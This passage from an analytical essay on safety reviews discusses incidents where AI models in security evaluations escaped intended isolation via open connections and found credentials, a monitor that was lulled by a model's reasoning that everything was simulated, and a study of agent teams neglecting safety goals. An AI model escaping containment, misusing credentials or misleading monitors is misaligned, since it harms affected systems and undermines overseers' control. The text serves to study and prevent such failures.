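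One careful infrastructure reviewer might have prevented all of the incidents, which is the strongest objection to calling this a boundary failure. Anthropic believes that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model's own environment had a direct internet connection, so trying to open any website would have revealed the problem. A reviewer who tested only the model's own machine could have missed the routes used in the other two well-documented cases. Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it was attacking.

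The table shows a possible gap between lenses, but it doesn't prove that any method would have caught the failure. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily sort the causes of the failure. A MAESTRO reviewer assigned to infrastructure might have skipped the connection test, and an open-ended reviewer might never have asked for the prompt.

Another gap arose because a whole part of the system lay outside the review, not because a failure fell between two lenses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to Anthropic, this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." Dividing the other parts of the system differently among reviewers wouldn't have brought evaluations into the review.

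People also disagree about which part failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner built all four tests. In July, Anthropic similarly called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Both explanations can be true, since the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' conduct determined what happened next. An organizer who accepted only one explanation would assign the next reviewers to only part of the problem.

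### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in teams of AI agents and tested ways to correct it.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents favored. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Treating just the 27 sepsis patients needed to meet the safety goal would cost an average of $1,445 per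 patient across the test set.

Either a single agent did the whole task, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. Teams caught a smaller share of the cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

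In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, and had to balance popularity against avoiding misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a team's behavior on one task poorly predicted its behavior on the other.

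The next table shows how much several changes raised the safety score above that of the basic nine-agent team, across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
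| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Naming a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task, though not with every model, and did almost nothing by itself on the news task. Combining the lead with a document of safety requirements worked most reliably. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's.

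None of the six review arrangements that Srinivasan and colleagues tried consistently closed the gap. They tested separate reviewers for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the system's safety also failed. The successful lead had similar instructions, but was the only one with that job and could change any file.

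Another model read the transcripts to find out what the agents had done. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Those three behaviors statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the safety lead's. The researchers didn't assign the behaviors at random, so these shares don't prove that the behaviors caused the advantages. On the news task, the same behaviors account for only 16% of the single agent's advantage.

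This applies only partly to reviewers. A reviewer with one lens, like a coder with one module, has a reason to treat problems elsewhere as someone else's. But the coders were building a system, not searching for flaws, and the score measures which trade-off they chose, not how many failures they recognized. The safety lead could also fix problems, whereas most reviewers can only report them. The experiment compared one agent with nine, not nine agents with lenses against nine open-ended ones. All the models were versions of Claude.

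### Remedies for boundary failures

An organizer can appoint an integrating reviewer, who has no lens and is responsible for how the parts fit together. Srinivasan and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this, subject to the limits above. In the Claude incidents, the integrating reviewer would have needed to see both Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network settings. Irregular now plans to work with its customers to document each test's setup and assumptions, which such a reviewer could then compare. It is also forming a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment.

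An integrating reviewer who hears the designers' full explanation may also come to believe it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic admits that its July report relied too heavily on what Claude had said it believed. It would be sensible to give the integrating reviewer the settings and logs before the designers' explanations.

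Another remedy is to let the lenses overlap, so that two reviewers are responsible for each boundary. For example, the prompt reviewer and the network reviewer could both check every statement about internet access. The Bosch paper's simulation supports overlap in principle, but it included no boundary failures, and neither experiment with STRIDE per interaction scored such failures separately. The safety-focused reviews in *Aligning AI Teams* give some reason to doubt that overlap works, since each reviewer had to consider both one module and the whole system, and this did not reliably help.

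In a final open-ended pass, one more reviewer looks for any kind of flaw after the others have finished. The invented shop example shows when this is worth doing. Three lens reviewers found 67.6% of the flaws inside a lens and 27.1% of those outside every lens. Adding a second reviewer with one of the same lenses raises these figures to 76.2% and 34.4%. For the same effort, an open-ended reviewer with a 30% chance of finding each flaw raises them to 77.3% and 49.0%. But if flaws outside every lens are so hard to find that the open-ended reviewer finds only 5% of them, the second figure is 30.7%, and another lens reviewer would have been the better choice.

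There is little real evidence for a final open-ended pass. At Savannah River, a second kind of review found risks the first had missed, but the open-ended pre-mortems came first, so the results don't show whether an open-ended pass should come last.

End-to-end scenarios follow one event through the whole system, such as an order note that leads to a refund. The closest evidence from human reviewers is the eSTRIDE comparison, in which the teams that traced important data found more high-priority threats. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and drew them as a flow. This revealed "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. Reviewers assigned one tactic each might not have recognized these techniques as shared. MITRE (2026) is also developing ways to act out attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organizations' chatbots.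 Neither MITRE project measures how many more failures people find this way.

Anthropic's tests after the incidents are more informative. Before the incidents, it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it later simulated one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. Anthropic designed this scenario with the incidents in mind, and the program running it tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But they show that a scenario with the right combination of conditions can trigger the failure repeatedly.

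Ordinary rehearsals would rarely have done so. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, 1,000 rehearsals would have less than a 10% chance of producing one, although the chance may have been higher in the tests that went wrong. Some of Anthropic's new rules for partners therefore target the conditions themselves. Before a test, partners should confirm that the task has a solution and have the model try to escape under supervision. They should also state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which remain correct even if someone has left a connection open.
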